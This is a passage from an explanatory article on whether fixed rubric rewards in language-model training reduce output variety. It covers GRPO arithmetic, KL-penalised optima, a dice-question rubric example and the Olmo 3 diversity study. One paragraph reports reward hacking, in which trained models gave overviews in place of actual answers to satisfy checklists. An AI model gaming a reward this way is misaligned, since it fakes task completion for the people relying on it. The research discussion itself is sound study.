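# Do fixed rubric rewards make language model outputs alike?

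## Rubric rewards and the kinds of variety a model can lose

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists what a piece of work should contain or do, usually with a weight for each item. Teachers have long graded essays with rubrics, and since 2025 AI researchers have used them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model writes an answer, and a second language model checks it against the list. The reward is the weighted share of the list that the answer satisfies, and training adjusts the model to increase this number. Chatbot answers often look alike, with headings, bulleted lists, a warm opening and an offer of further help at the end. A reward based on one unchanging list is an obvious possible cause of this similarity.

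Rubric rewards come late in a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, commonly in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers from people or a stronger model. In preference optimization, training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

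### From a list to a number

Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to score, since a program can compare the final number with an answer key or run the code against tests. A request to explain a diagnosis to a worried patient has no answer key. Developers previously scored such answers with a reward model, a network that learns from many human choices between pairs of answers and then outputs a single number. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the drawbacks of reward models: the preference data are expensive, developers lose control over which qualities count, and the model can favor length and formatting. Rubrics were introduced partly to correct this bias toward superficial form.

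Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the method its plainest formulation. A prompt *x* has *k* criteria, and criterion *j* has a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*. A language model acting as judge reads the answer *y* and returns *c<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

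Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. In one version of the method, the weights were 1.0 for an "essential" criterion, 0.7 for an "important" one, 0.3 for an "optional" one and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, for a total of 2.9. An answer that meets all but the optional criterion earns 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. If mentioning one more fact would meet the optional criterion, adding a sentence raises the score to 1.0, and the formula does not penalize the extra sentence.

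Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the judge receives the whole list with its weights and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This rating replaces the sum above, so the judge's own biases can affect the result more. Wolfe lists several known biases of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own answers.

The word "fixed" has two meanings in this literature. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to "fixed criteria", such as helpfulness, that are the same for every prompt, and they write a separate checklist for each instruction instead. But a checklist written for one prompt can still stay the same throughout training, and that is the sense of "fixed" that matters for the question here. Whether the criteria vary by prompt still makes a difference, because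 one generic list pushes every answer toward the same features, whereas prompt-specific lists could at least reward a table for one prompt and a plain paragraph for another.

Both of those papers appeared in July 2025 and built on earlier work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI (2022), in which written principles guide a model's feedback on answers, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written rules directly into rewards for safety training. The 2025 papers added scale and specificity. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues did the same for 130,000 instructions from real conversations, using yes/no questions, each rated from 0 to 100 for importance.

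The checklist method trains differently from the other, using preference optimization although it is called reinforcement learning. The model wrote two answers to each instruction, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, with scores averaged over 25 readings. Where a short program could verify an item, its result counted too. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

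They also report that in initial experiments the models sometimes produced a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it is meant to represent. They responded by adding the same requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly, without excess or off-topic material, and match its tone to the context. They don't report how often the problem occurred, but their account does show that people working with checklists ran into a stock form of answer almost at once, and that it was primarily a problem of quality.

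### One update, step by step

Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that they take from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. One update begins with a prompt, for which the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in their runs, with enough randomness in the choice of words that the answers differ. The judge scores each one. The algorithm then compares every answer with its own group of *G* answers:

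$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*A<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage of answer *i*, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards in the group are. Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With four answers that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

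Three consequences of this arithmetic bear on templates.

The advantage applies to the whole answer. If the best of sixteen answers happens to open with a heading, training makes the heading more likely along with the correct dose or the correct proof. Over thousands of prompts, such coincidences should average out unless headings are correlated with high scores, for instance because a judge finds the required items more easily in an answer divided into sections.

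A criterion that every answer in the group meets adds the same amount to each reward, so it doesn't affect how the answers compare. The reward therefore pushes the policy toward a feature only while some answers in the group lack it. Once every answer has the feature, nothing in the reward pushes the policy back toward answers without it.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so replacing the four scores above with 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 still gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Late in training, when most answers satisfy all the heavily weighted criteria, they may differ only on a trivial one, and GRPO gives that difference as large an update as it would give a major one.

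Many training runs include a restraint as well. Shan and Shao write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the price. If the policy could take any shape at all, the best solution would give each answer a probability proportional to

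$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original relative odds. If the starting model wrote a plain paragraph three times as often as a bulleted list, and both score 0.9, the ratio stays at three to one. If the list instead scores 0.1 higher than the paragraph, its odds relative to the paragraph grow by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.05 and about 22,000 when β is 0.01.

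A fixed rubric does not have to make answers alike. In the ideal case, it removes variety only where the criteria, or the judge applying them, score one form of answer above another, though a small gap can be enough. But real training runs for a limited number of steps on small samples, and a form that happens to do well early can crowd out another that would have scored the same. When β is zero, a policy that produces only one perfect answer has the same objective value as a policy that produces fifty different ones.

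### Three kinds of variety

Someone who says "the answers all sound the same" could mean at least three different things. Within-prompt diversity is how much several answers to one prompt differ. Across-prompt diversity is how much the form of the answers changes from one prompt to another. Similarity between models is how much answers from different developers' systems resemble each other.

A model can lose one kind of diversity and keep the other. Suppose that, after training, a model answers three prompts four times each: how to remove a wine stain, why the sky is blue, and a toast for a retiring colleague. The four stain answers recommend salt, soda water, vinegar and a dry cleaner, the four explanations of the sky take different routes, and the four toasts tell different stories. But all twelve answers restate the request, put three bold headings over short lists and close with an offer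 to help further. This model has kept much of its within-prompt diversity of content and lost nearly all of its across-prompt diversity. A second model might do the reverse, giving the same numbered steps for the stain every time, the same paragraph about scattered light and the same rhymed toast. A user would have to ask the second model the same question more than once to notice the repetition.

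We can't tell from either case how alike the two models are. Each could have its own rigid habit, making them easy to tell apart, or both could vary widely over the same range of answers. An experiment that trains one model on one rubric can't measure this third kind of variety, the variety between models, yet the complaint that all chatbots sound the same is largely about it.

A model can also change its style without losing variety. If it wrote plain paragraphs for every prompt before training and lists with headings for every prompt afterwards, its style has changed, but its across-prompt diversity was low both before and after. Variety is also separate from quality, since twelve answers in one template may all be correct.

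### What the measures pick up

The cheapest measure is policy entropy, which comes straight from the model's next-word probabilities during training:

$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\ln p(w)$$

Two equally likely next words give an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split gives 0.33. Averaging entropy over all positions in an answer shows researchers early that the policy is narrowing, but not which kind of variety is being lost. A model can have high entropy because it is choosing between synonyms such as "big" and "large", even if all its answers mean the same thing. If the first word instead commits the model to one of four quite different plans, and the words after it are nearly certain, the average is low although the answers vary. Some decline in entropy also comes from learning, as when a model becomes sure of a correct sum.

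Word overlap is measured on finished answers. Wolfe describes the older metrics BLEU and ROUGE, which count the runs of words that an output shares with a reference answer. Researchers can use the same kind of count to compare one model's answers with each other. High overlap reveals stock phrases and near-copies, but the count misses paraphrases. It also misses the similarity between the first model's answers in the invented case whenever their headings use words from the topic, since "Treating the stain" and "Scattering of light" share no words. Length also affects the count, because longer texts repeat common phrases more.

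Embedding similarity addresses the paraphrase problem. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The average distance between answers then indicates how much their content differs. This is a sensible measure of whether the advice varies across the four stain answers, but a poor measure of variety in form. The distance between answers to different prompts depends mostly on their subjects, so twelve answers in an identical template can look far apart because they discuss stains, skies and retirements.

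Counts of headings, list items and bold phrases measure the visible template directly, and they are exact and repeatable. They miss templates made of sentences, such as a habitual compliment to the user or a closing caution. The average count can also mislead on its own, because an average of five list items per answer may mean five in every answer, or ten in half of them and none in the rest. A rise in the average shows a change in style, but only the variation in counts from prompt to prompt is evidence about across-prompt diversity.

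The remaining option is to show a language model or a person a whole set of answers and ask how alike they are. This can reveal similarities that the counts miss, such as every answer starting with reassurance, then giving a list, then hedging. The result depends on the wording of the question and the size of the set. A model used this way also has the biases of model judges, and it may fail to notice a habit that it shares.

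### The same complaint about school essays

Teachers were arguing about whether rubrics standardize writing long before rubrics were used to train language models. Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, held that standardized writing is not good writing, because good writing demands individual expression. Kohn (2006), in *The Trouble with Rubrics*, reports that she cited research in which compliance with a rubric tended to raise scores but produced "vacuous" writing. Education Week (2001) relayed critics who said that many teachers were reducing writing lessons to a formula for state exams. Hillocks (2003), in *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing*, drew on a study of writing tests in five American states that involved more than 350 people. In Texas and Illinois, few of the top-scoring sample papers contained any evidence for their claims, while New York's criteria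 required evidence, and Hillocks expected pupils to learn accordingly. His findings show what the tests rewarded, but he did not measure how alike the essays became. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 critical publications and judged that, with a few exceptions, their evidence was neither direct nor strong. According to Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, they answered the objection about standardization by attributing the distortion to high stakes and not to rubrics as such. This reply is weaker for language models, because in reinforcement learning the training acts only on the score. Models also differ from pupils, who can read the rubric and write to it, whereas the policy in GRPO normally gets only the prompt and drifts toward whatever scored well. Campbell and Bokhove also relay a distinction that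 applies better to models, between a surface criterion such as "Write five paragraphs" and a substantive one such as "Write a compelling thesis", which an essay can meet in any number of forms.

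## A rubric for a dice question, and how it scores two styles of answer

Rubrics for language models also mix surface and substantive criteria, often in a single list. One rubric has sixteen criteria for answers to a one-line question: what is the probability that a roll of an ordinary six-sided die is neither a multiple of 5 nor an odd number? Only 2, 4 and 6 qualify, so the answer is one half. One criterion requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings, and another requires the calculation to be in a block of LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics.

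*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints this rubric in full, along with one for a medical question. Both come from RubricHub (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 110,000 questions, each with its own rubric.

### Where the headings came from

Language models wrote RubricHub's rubrics in three stages. First, a model drafted a list of criteria from a question, a reference answer and a set of principles for good criteria. Next, a model merged drafts from several systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, into one list. In the last stage, which Li and colleagues call difficulty evolution, a model examined two high-scoring reference answers and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional rather than merely excellent. In their programming example, "Is the code correct?" becomes a requirement about edge cases and running time. The researchers wanted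 the rubrics to leave strong models room to improve, and even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6.

They also warn that a rubric from a single model can set narrow standards and fail to recognize valid answers that are presented differently. To address this, they merged drafts from several models. Merging helps only to the extent that the models' preferences differ. If all of them favor headings, the merged rubric will too.

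The printed lists don't mark which criteria difficulty evolution added, but some appear to come from it. The medical question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow. One criterion requires the answer to say that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another requires the same two statements in a section titled "Upper Age Limit". In the dice rubric, one criterion requires a logical, step-by-step order, and a similar one requires the four numbered sections. A plausible explanation is that short questions leave little substance to add. Once two reference answers both give the right fraction, they differ mostly in layout. The principles may also contribute, since they require criteria to be unambiguous and verifiable through observable evidence, and a judge can count four headings more easily than it can recognize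 a good explanation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, refine rubrics in a similar way, by having a model identify what separates the two best answers available. They argue that a rubric can learn from such answers while staying insensitive to their incidental features. The dice rubric looks like a counterexample, because the question doesn't call for LaTeX. Still, developers have a good reason to refine rubrics this way. In the paper's tests on health prompts, a model trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs of strong answers won 34.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, against 21.7% for a model trained on the unrefined rubrics.

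### Sorting the criteria

Some criteria explicitly name a form. Others describe a quality, such as good order, that a judge may credit more readily when the answer has a certain form. The rest concern content. The criteria in the two rubrics divide roughly as follows.

| Kind of criterion | Dice question | Nursemaid's elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Names a form or a wording | 2: at least four numbered sections with headings; a LaTeX block showing both fractions | 6: a section titled "Upper Age Limit"; a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors; the exact phrase "ligament laxity"; two synonyms, each at least twice; the peak age in its own sentence; both ends of the wider age range in one sentence |
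| A form can satisfy it cheaply | 2: a logical, step-by-step order; concise and easy to follow | 1: the age range in a brief, direct statement, for example in the first sentence |
| Content | 12: the six outcomes, the excluded numbers, the formula, the result and so on | 9: the age ranges, the anatomical reasons, no digression into treatment |

Someone else might sort a few of these criteria differently. For example, using terms consistently is partly a matter of content and partly of wording. But the criteria requiring headed sections and LaTeX are clearly about formatting.

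Yang and colleagues also describe generic criteria that recur across prompts, such as "uses clear language" or "well-organized". They point out that a model could satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. A generic criterion can encourage a template more than the demand for an "Upper Age Limit" section, which applies to one question, because the same trick earns the reward on every prompt that has the criterion.

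### Scoring the two styles

Suppose a model answers the dice question in a short paragraph. It explains that the wording rules out every multiple of 5 and every odd number. The possible outcomes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The odd ones are 1, 3 and 5, and the only multiple of 5 is 5, which is already among the odd numbers and so counts once. That leaves 2, 4 and 6, and three favorable outcomes out of six give P = 3/6 = 1/2. A fair judge should find that this answer meets all twelve content criteria, as well as the criteria for order and concision. It fails only the two criteria that require a particular form.

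Yang and colleagues print the lists without weights. If all sixteen criteria count equally, the paragraph scores 14/16, or 0.875. Splitting the same paragraph into four numbered sections with headings and setting the calculation in LaTeX raises the score to 1.0, although the mathematics is identical.

Nothing in the reward offsets this. Li and colleagues tried criteria with negative weights, which subtract points for a fault, but dropped them because judges applied them unreliably. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with positive weights only, and 63.2 with penalties. Dropping them was sensible for quality, but it means an unnecessary heading loses points only if it makes the answer fail a positive criterion, such as the one for concision.

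### From a score gap to a share of answers

How much does a gap of 0.125 matter? The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>. Let *h* be the share of answers with headings before training and *h\** their share at the optimum. If every headed answer scores *d* more than every prose answer, the odds change by a single factor:

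$$\frac{h^*}{1-h^*}=\frac{h}{1-h}\;e^{d/\beta}$$

If 20% of the starting model's answers to the dice question have headings, the odds of a heading are 1 to 4, or 0.25. At β = 0.05, the factor is *e*<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12.2, which raises the odds to about 3.05 and the share of answers with headings to about 75%. At β = 0.02, the factor is about 518 and the share is about 99%. The table adds a case in which the two form criteria carry half the weight of the others, which shrinks the gap to 1/15.

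| β | Equal scores | Form criteria at half weight (gap 0.067) | Equal weights (gap 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When the share rises from 20% to 75%, the model's style changes a lot, but its layouts remain varied. At 20%, two randomly chosen answers to the dice question have the same layout 68% of the time, mostly because both are prose. At 75%, they match about 63% of the time, so the layouts are slightly more mixed than before. At 99%, they match about 98% of the time, and almost no variety is left. The same rubric can therefore change the style at one setting of β and reduce within-prompt diversity at another.

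Without a KL penalty, even the smallest gap in score means the optimal policy never writes prose. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* made the general point in 2022 that if one text scores higher than all others, the policy that maximizes reward alone produces only that text. Li and colleagues switched the KL penalty off in their own training on RubricHub.

### What the mathematics proves

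The most thorough treatment of this formula is by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse means that a policy concentrates on one kind of output although other kinds are just as good. The 2026 conference version has a slightly narrower title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The central result is the ratio between any two answers at the optimum, π\*:

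$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely makes the better one more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero at any β. If both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, one particular β makes the answers equally likely at the optimum. For the headed and prose answers to the dice question, this happens at β = 0.125/ln 4, or about 0.09. The researchers tested this kind of prediction on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs, two of them good, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted that the policy would switch from favoring one to favoring the other at β of about 0.132, and the trained policy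 switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

The proof assumes that training finds the optimum and that the model is flexible enough to represent it. Neither is certain for a real language model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines pass-or-fail rewards when the model cannot reach the ideal distribution. When β is small enough, any policy with a higher share of passing answers beats one that stays closer to the starting model, so training tends toward policies that produce very few different answers. This prediction is qualitative, but it suggests that the formula can understate the loss of variety.

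GX-Chen and colleagues also use "mode collapse" in a particular sense in the proof. They count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. A model that uses headings in 20% of its answers both before and after training, when all answers score the same, falls short of this standard because good answers that were rare stay rare. But training has not made its answers any more alike, so the equal-reward result is reassuring about whether a rubric makes outputs more similar.

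*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but this is a weak guarantee. With β at 0.02, about 0.8% of answers to the dice question would be prose, so a user who asked for sixteen answers would get no prose about 88% of the time.

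### Sixteen answers in one group

The formula describes where training would end, and GRPO's arithmetic determines the strength of each update. For example, a group might contain sixteen answers to the dice question, all with perfect content. Four have headings and LaTeX and score 1.0, and the other twelve are prose and score 0.875. The mean is about 0.906 and the standard deviation about 0.054, so the advantages are +1.73 for the headed answers and −0.58 for the prose.

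GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are √3 and −1/√3 whatever the size of the gap. Giving the form criteria half weight, which cut the headed share from 75% to 49% in the table, doesn't change the advantages here, and neither would giving them a hundredth of the weight. When every answer in the group meets all the content criteria, the update depends only on form.

Early in training, the answers also vary in content. Suppose the content part of the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 within the group and is unrelated to layout. The average headed answer then has an advantage about 0.6 above that of the average prose answer. After the model has mastered the content, the difference is about 2.3. The push toward headings becomes nearly four times as strong, even though the rubric hasn't changed, because the model has learned everything else on it.

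A KL penalty may be less effective here than the table suggests. If developers add it as a separate term that GRPO doesn't standardize, it has to counter an advantage difference of at least 2 in a group like this one, instead of a raw reward gap of 0.125. At β = 0.05, the penalty would then have almost no effect on the final share of answers with headings.

### Brevity, mixed forms and neutral rubrics

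One criterion in the dice rubric can count against the headings, because it requires a concise explanation free of irrelevant material. If the judge decides that four sections are too many for a one-line question, the headed answer drops to 15/16, which halves its lead over prose. At β = 0.05, its share at the optimum is then about 47% instead of 75%. The headed answer still scores higher than prose because two criteria reward its form, only one rewards brevity, and all count equally.

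The medical rubric has two criteria for restraint, one for stating the age range briefly and one against digressions, and two for layout, one for a titled section and one for a numbered list. A long structured answer that fails both restraint criteria would tie with a short paragraph that fails only the two layout criteria. But the brevity criterion suggests giving the age range in the first sentence. An answer that opens with one direct sentence and continues with a titled section and a numbered list could therefore meet all sixteen criteria, which would make the brief statement the standard opening of the template.

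A better objection is that specific criteria can require different forms for different questions. The dice rubric calls for LaTeX and the medical one for a list of anatomical factors, while a rubric for a condolence letter might call for neither. If form criteria varied enough, they could increase across-prompt diversity, because the model would learn to fit the layout to the question. Two examples are too few to show how much these criteria vary across 110,000 rubrics, especially since Yang and colleagues chose them to illustrate criteria that overlap in wording.

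But the model is given only the question, and nothing in it indicates that this rubric rewards a section titled "Upper Age Limit". The model can learn only what works across prompts, and numbered items and headings earn points on both of these questions. Prompts whose rubrics don't mention layout won't correct the habit, because if answers with headings and answers in prose score the same there, the reward favors neither. Only prompts on which headings lose points can correct it.

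Removing the two form criteria from the dice rubric would make it neutral in style. Both answers would meet all fourteen remaining criteria, and headed answers would stay at 20% at the optimum for any β above zero. This holds only if the judge is neutral too. Suppose the judge wrongly fails one prose answer in five on the criterion for logical order and always passes headed ones. The average reward gap is then only about 0.014, but it raises the headed share to about 34% at β = 0.02 and to nearly 100% at β = 0.001. Under GRPO, if the judge fails three prose answers on that criterion in a group of sixteen perfect answers, those three get an advantage of −2.08.

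Even exactly equal scores may not preserve variety in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both answers the same reward. In theory, the two numbers should have kept their starting ratio. The team repeated ordinary KL-penalized training across a range of β values, and all but one of the runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. Unless the model almost never wrote 2 at the start, training removed more variety than the optimum requires. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a compatible conclusion, attributing collapse among outcomes of similar quality to maximizing average reward and not just to poor exploration or a weak penalty.

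The same researchers found a much smaller effect on open questions than on the choice between two digits. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on real chat prompts, using a reward model instead of a rubric. The average number of functionally distinct answers per prompt went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while diversity of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. Their proposed remedy raises the reward of good but unlikely answers so that, at the optimum, all answers scoring above a chosen threshold are equally likely. One version raised the average number of distinct answers to 4.62. On the dice question, the remedy would protect the prose paragraph only if the threshold were 0.875 or lower.

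## How much variety ordinary post-training removes, stage by stage

A model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, and often preference optimization, before rubric training begins. These earlier stages cause some of the sameness in its answers, but a researcher who compared the finished model only with the raw pretrained one would attribute all of it to the rubric. To isolate the rubric's effect, the researcher needs to know how much variety the earlier stages remove on their own.

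Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Some later researchers blamed supervised fine-tuning and others blamed preference optimization, but they studied different tasks. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one family of models through every stage.

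### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. All thirteen have about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, before any post-training. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

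The two main lines were fine-tuned on different examples. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The researchers tested every model on 15 tasks, among them summaries, programming, mathematics, everyday instructions and questions on contested topics. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and discarded Think's reasoning, so that only the final answers counted. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. They also counted distinct runs of words and used a classifier to detect answers that contradict each other. The fourth measure, the Vendi score, turns the embedding similarities into an effective number of different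 answers:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The *λ<sub>i</sub>* are the eigenvalues of the similarity table, scaled to add up to 1. Sixteen identical answers give a score of 1, and sixteen unrelated ones give 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and the rest zero, so the score is 2. This score uses the same embeddings as the first measure, so agreement between the two is no extra confirmation.

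The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Both lines lost roughly two thirds of their variety in content, and very little of that loss came from reinforcement learning. So a rubric reward applied to a finished assistant acts on answers that are already much alike.

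The number of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose while the embedding distance between outputs fell, so the trained models were expressing nearly the same content in varied words. Word overlap alone would not have shown this loss of variety.

### How much the training data explain

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lines to their data. In their account, Think narrowed in a single step because it imitated two teachers that were trained in similar ways and cover a narrow range of answers. This left DPO little variety to remove. When Instruct moved on to examples from more sources, it regained a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost, but DPO then removed most of that gain. The −38 in the table is Instruct's net change after an initial 62% loss and this partial recovery.

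The comparison is informative, but it covers only two lines, and they differ in more than the number of teachers. Only one has reasoning traces in its data, and one started from the other's fine-tuned weights. The averages also hide exceptions on the kinds of prompt that matter most for chatbots. The next table shows embedding distances on four tasks: Alpaca (everyday instructions), WildBench (difficult requests from real users), PRISM (contested topics) and XSum (very short news summaries).

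| Model | Alpaca | WildBench | PRISM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.408 | 0.451 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.118 | 0.154 | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Think, final | 0.146 | 0.173 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.141 | 0.282 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Instruct, final | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
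| RL-Zero-General | 0.155 | 0.279 | 0.372 | 0.404 |

The broader data clearly helped on news summaries, where Instruct still had a distance of 0.282 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.090 for Think. On WildBench, Instruct had the lower distance, 0.129 compared with 0.160 for Think. More teachers may preserve variety, but for the kinds of requests people send to chatbots, this evidence suggests the opposite, if anything. Both lines end with similar variety, and the researchers conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls more than its final level.

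### What the reinforcement learning stage can tell us

On the three open-ended tasks in the table, the stage lowered Instruct's distances by less than 0.01 and slightly raised Think's. One might expect a large loss, because both lines used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. One likely reason for the small change is that training stopped far short of the mathematical optimum. Another is that the reward had little to do with how a model answers an everyday request.

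Karouzos and colleagues describe the rewards in this stage as verifiable, like a test of whether code runs or a final number is correct. If so, we can't estimate a rubric's effect from the small change in variety here, because a rubric can also award points for form.

The effect could also be larger on tasks with one dominant way to succeed. On grade-school arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning cut Instruct's distance from 0.141 to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's variety. The researchers attribute this to the reward concentrating the policy on the most common correct method.

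The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety on average, but individual results differed widely. RL-Zero-General, the variant trained for general prompts, kept 83% of the base model's distance on WildBench but only 49% on Alpaca. The variants for code and for instruction following fell almost as far on Alpaca, while the mathematics variant hardly changed. The researchers propose that more specific rewards remove more variety, since the instruction-following variant kept 99% on average over all tasks and the code variant 88%. The Alpaca figures don't fit that order. Longer training doesn't explain them either, because a later code variant, trained for more steps, stayed at 0.314. The reason is unclear, but reinforcement learning alone can halve the variety of answers to ordinary instructions or leave it almost unchanged.

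### Lost variety and lost mistakes

Some of the missing variety consisted of wrong answers. If a model answers an arithmetic problem with 12, 15, 40 and 7 before training and always gives the correct 12 afterwards, its answers vary less because they are more accurate. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance twice for six tasks with checkable answers, once over all sixteen answers and once over only the correct ones. If the distance also drops among correct answers, the model has stopped giving some of the correct answers it used to give.

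The share of the drop in variety that persisted among correct answers differed widely between tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. It was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. IFEval is the task most like a rubric, because a response can satisfy an explicit instruction in many ways, and it also showed the largest share of genuine narrowing.

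Such a division isn't possible for requests with no correct answer, although a model judge preferred the post-trained models by wide margins on most open-ended tasks. In fiction, they beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons while losing 63% of their variety. Since quality rose as variety fell, neither figure can be used as a measure of the other.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning aloud narrowed Think's answers. They suppressed the reasoning when the model was run and concluded that variety did not recover. That holds for the prompts closest to ordinary chat, where the distance rose only from 0.146 to 0.161 on Alpaca and from 0.173 to 0.181 on WildBench. But summaries did become more varied. The distance doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and more than doubled on another summarization task. Judged quality on that second task fell by 48%, so some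 of the regained variety was probably just bad summaries.

All four measures compare answers to the same prompt, and none counts headings or lists. The study gives a solid baseline for how much the content of answers to one prompt varies, but it does not show whether the Olmo models came to use one layout for every question.

### Whether the base model was already narrow

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrow range of answers is already latent in the base model, and that later stages reveal and strengthen it. They dispute the usual reading of such figures, which is that post-training creates the sameness.

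The table shows the average embedding similarity between answers to the same request, where 1 would mean identical. The answers come from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another open family, with 50 sampled for each of 100 open-ended requests. The requests come from other researchers, who had found that they draw similar answers from language models.

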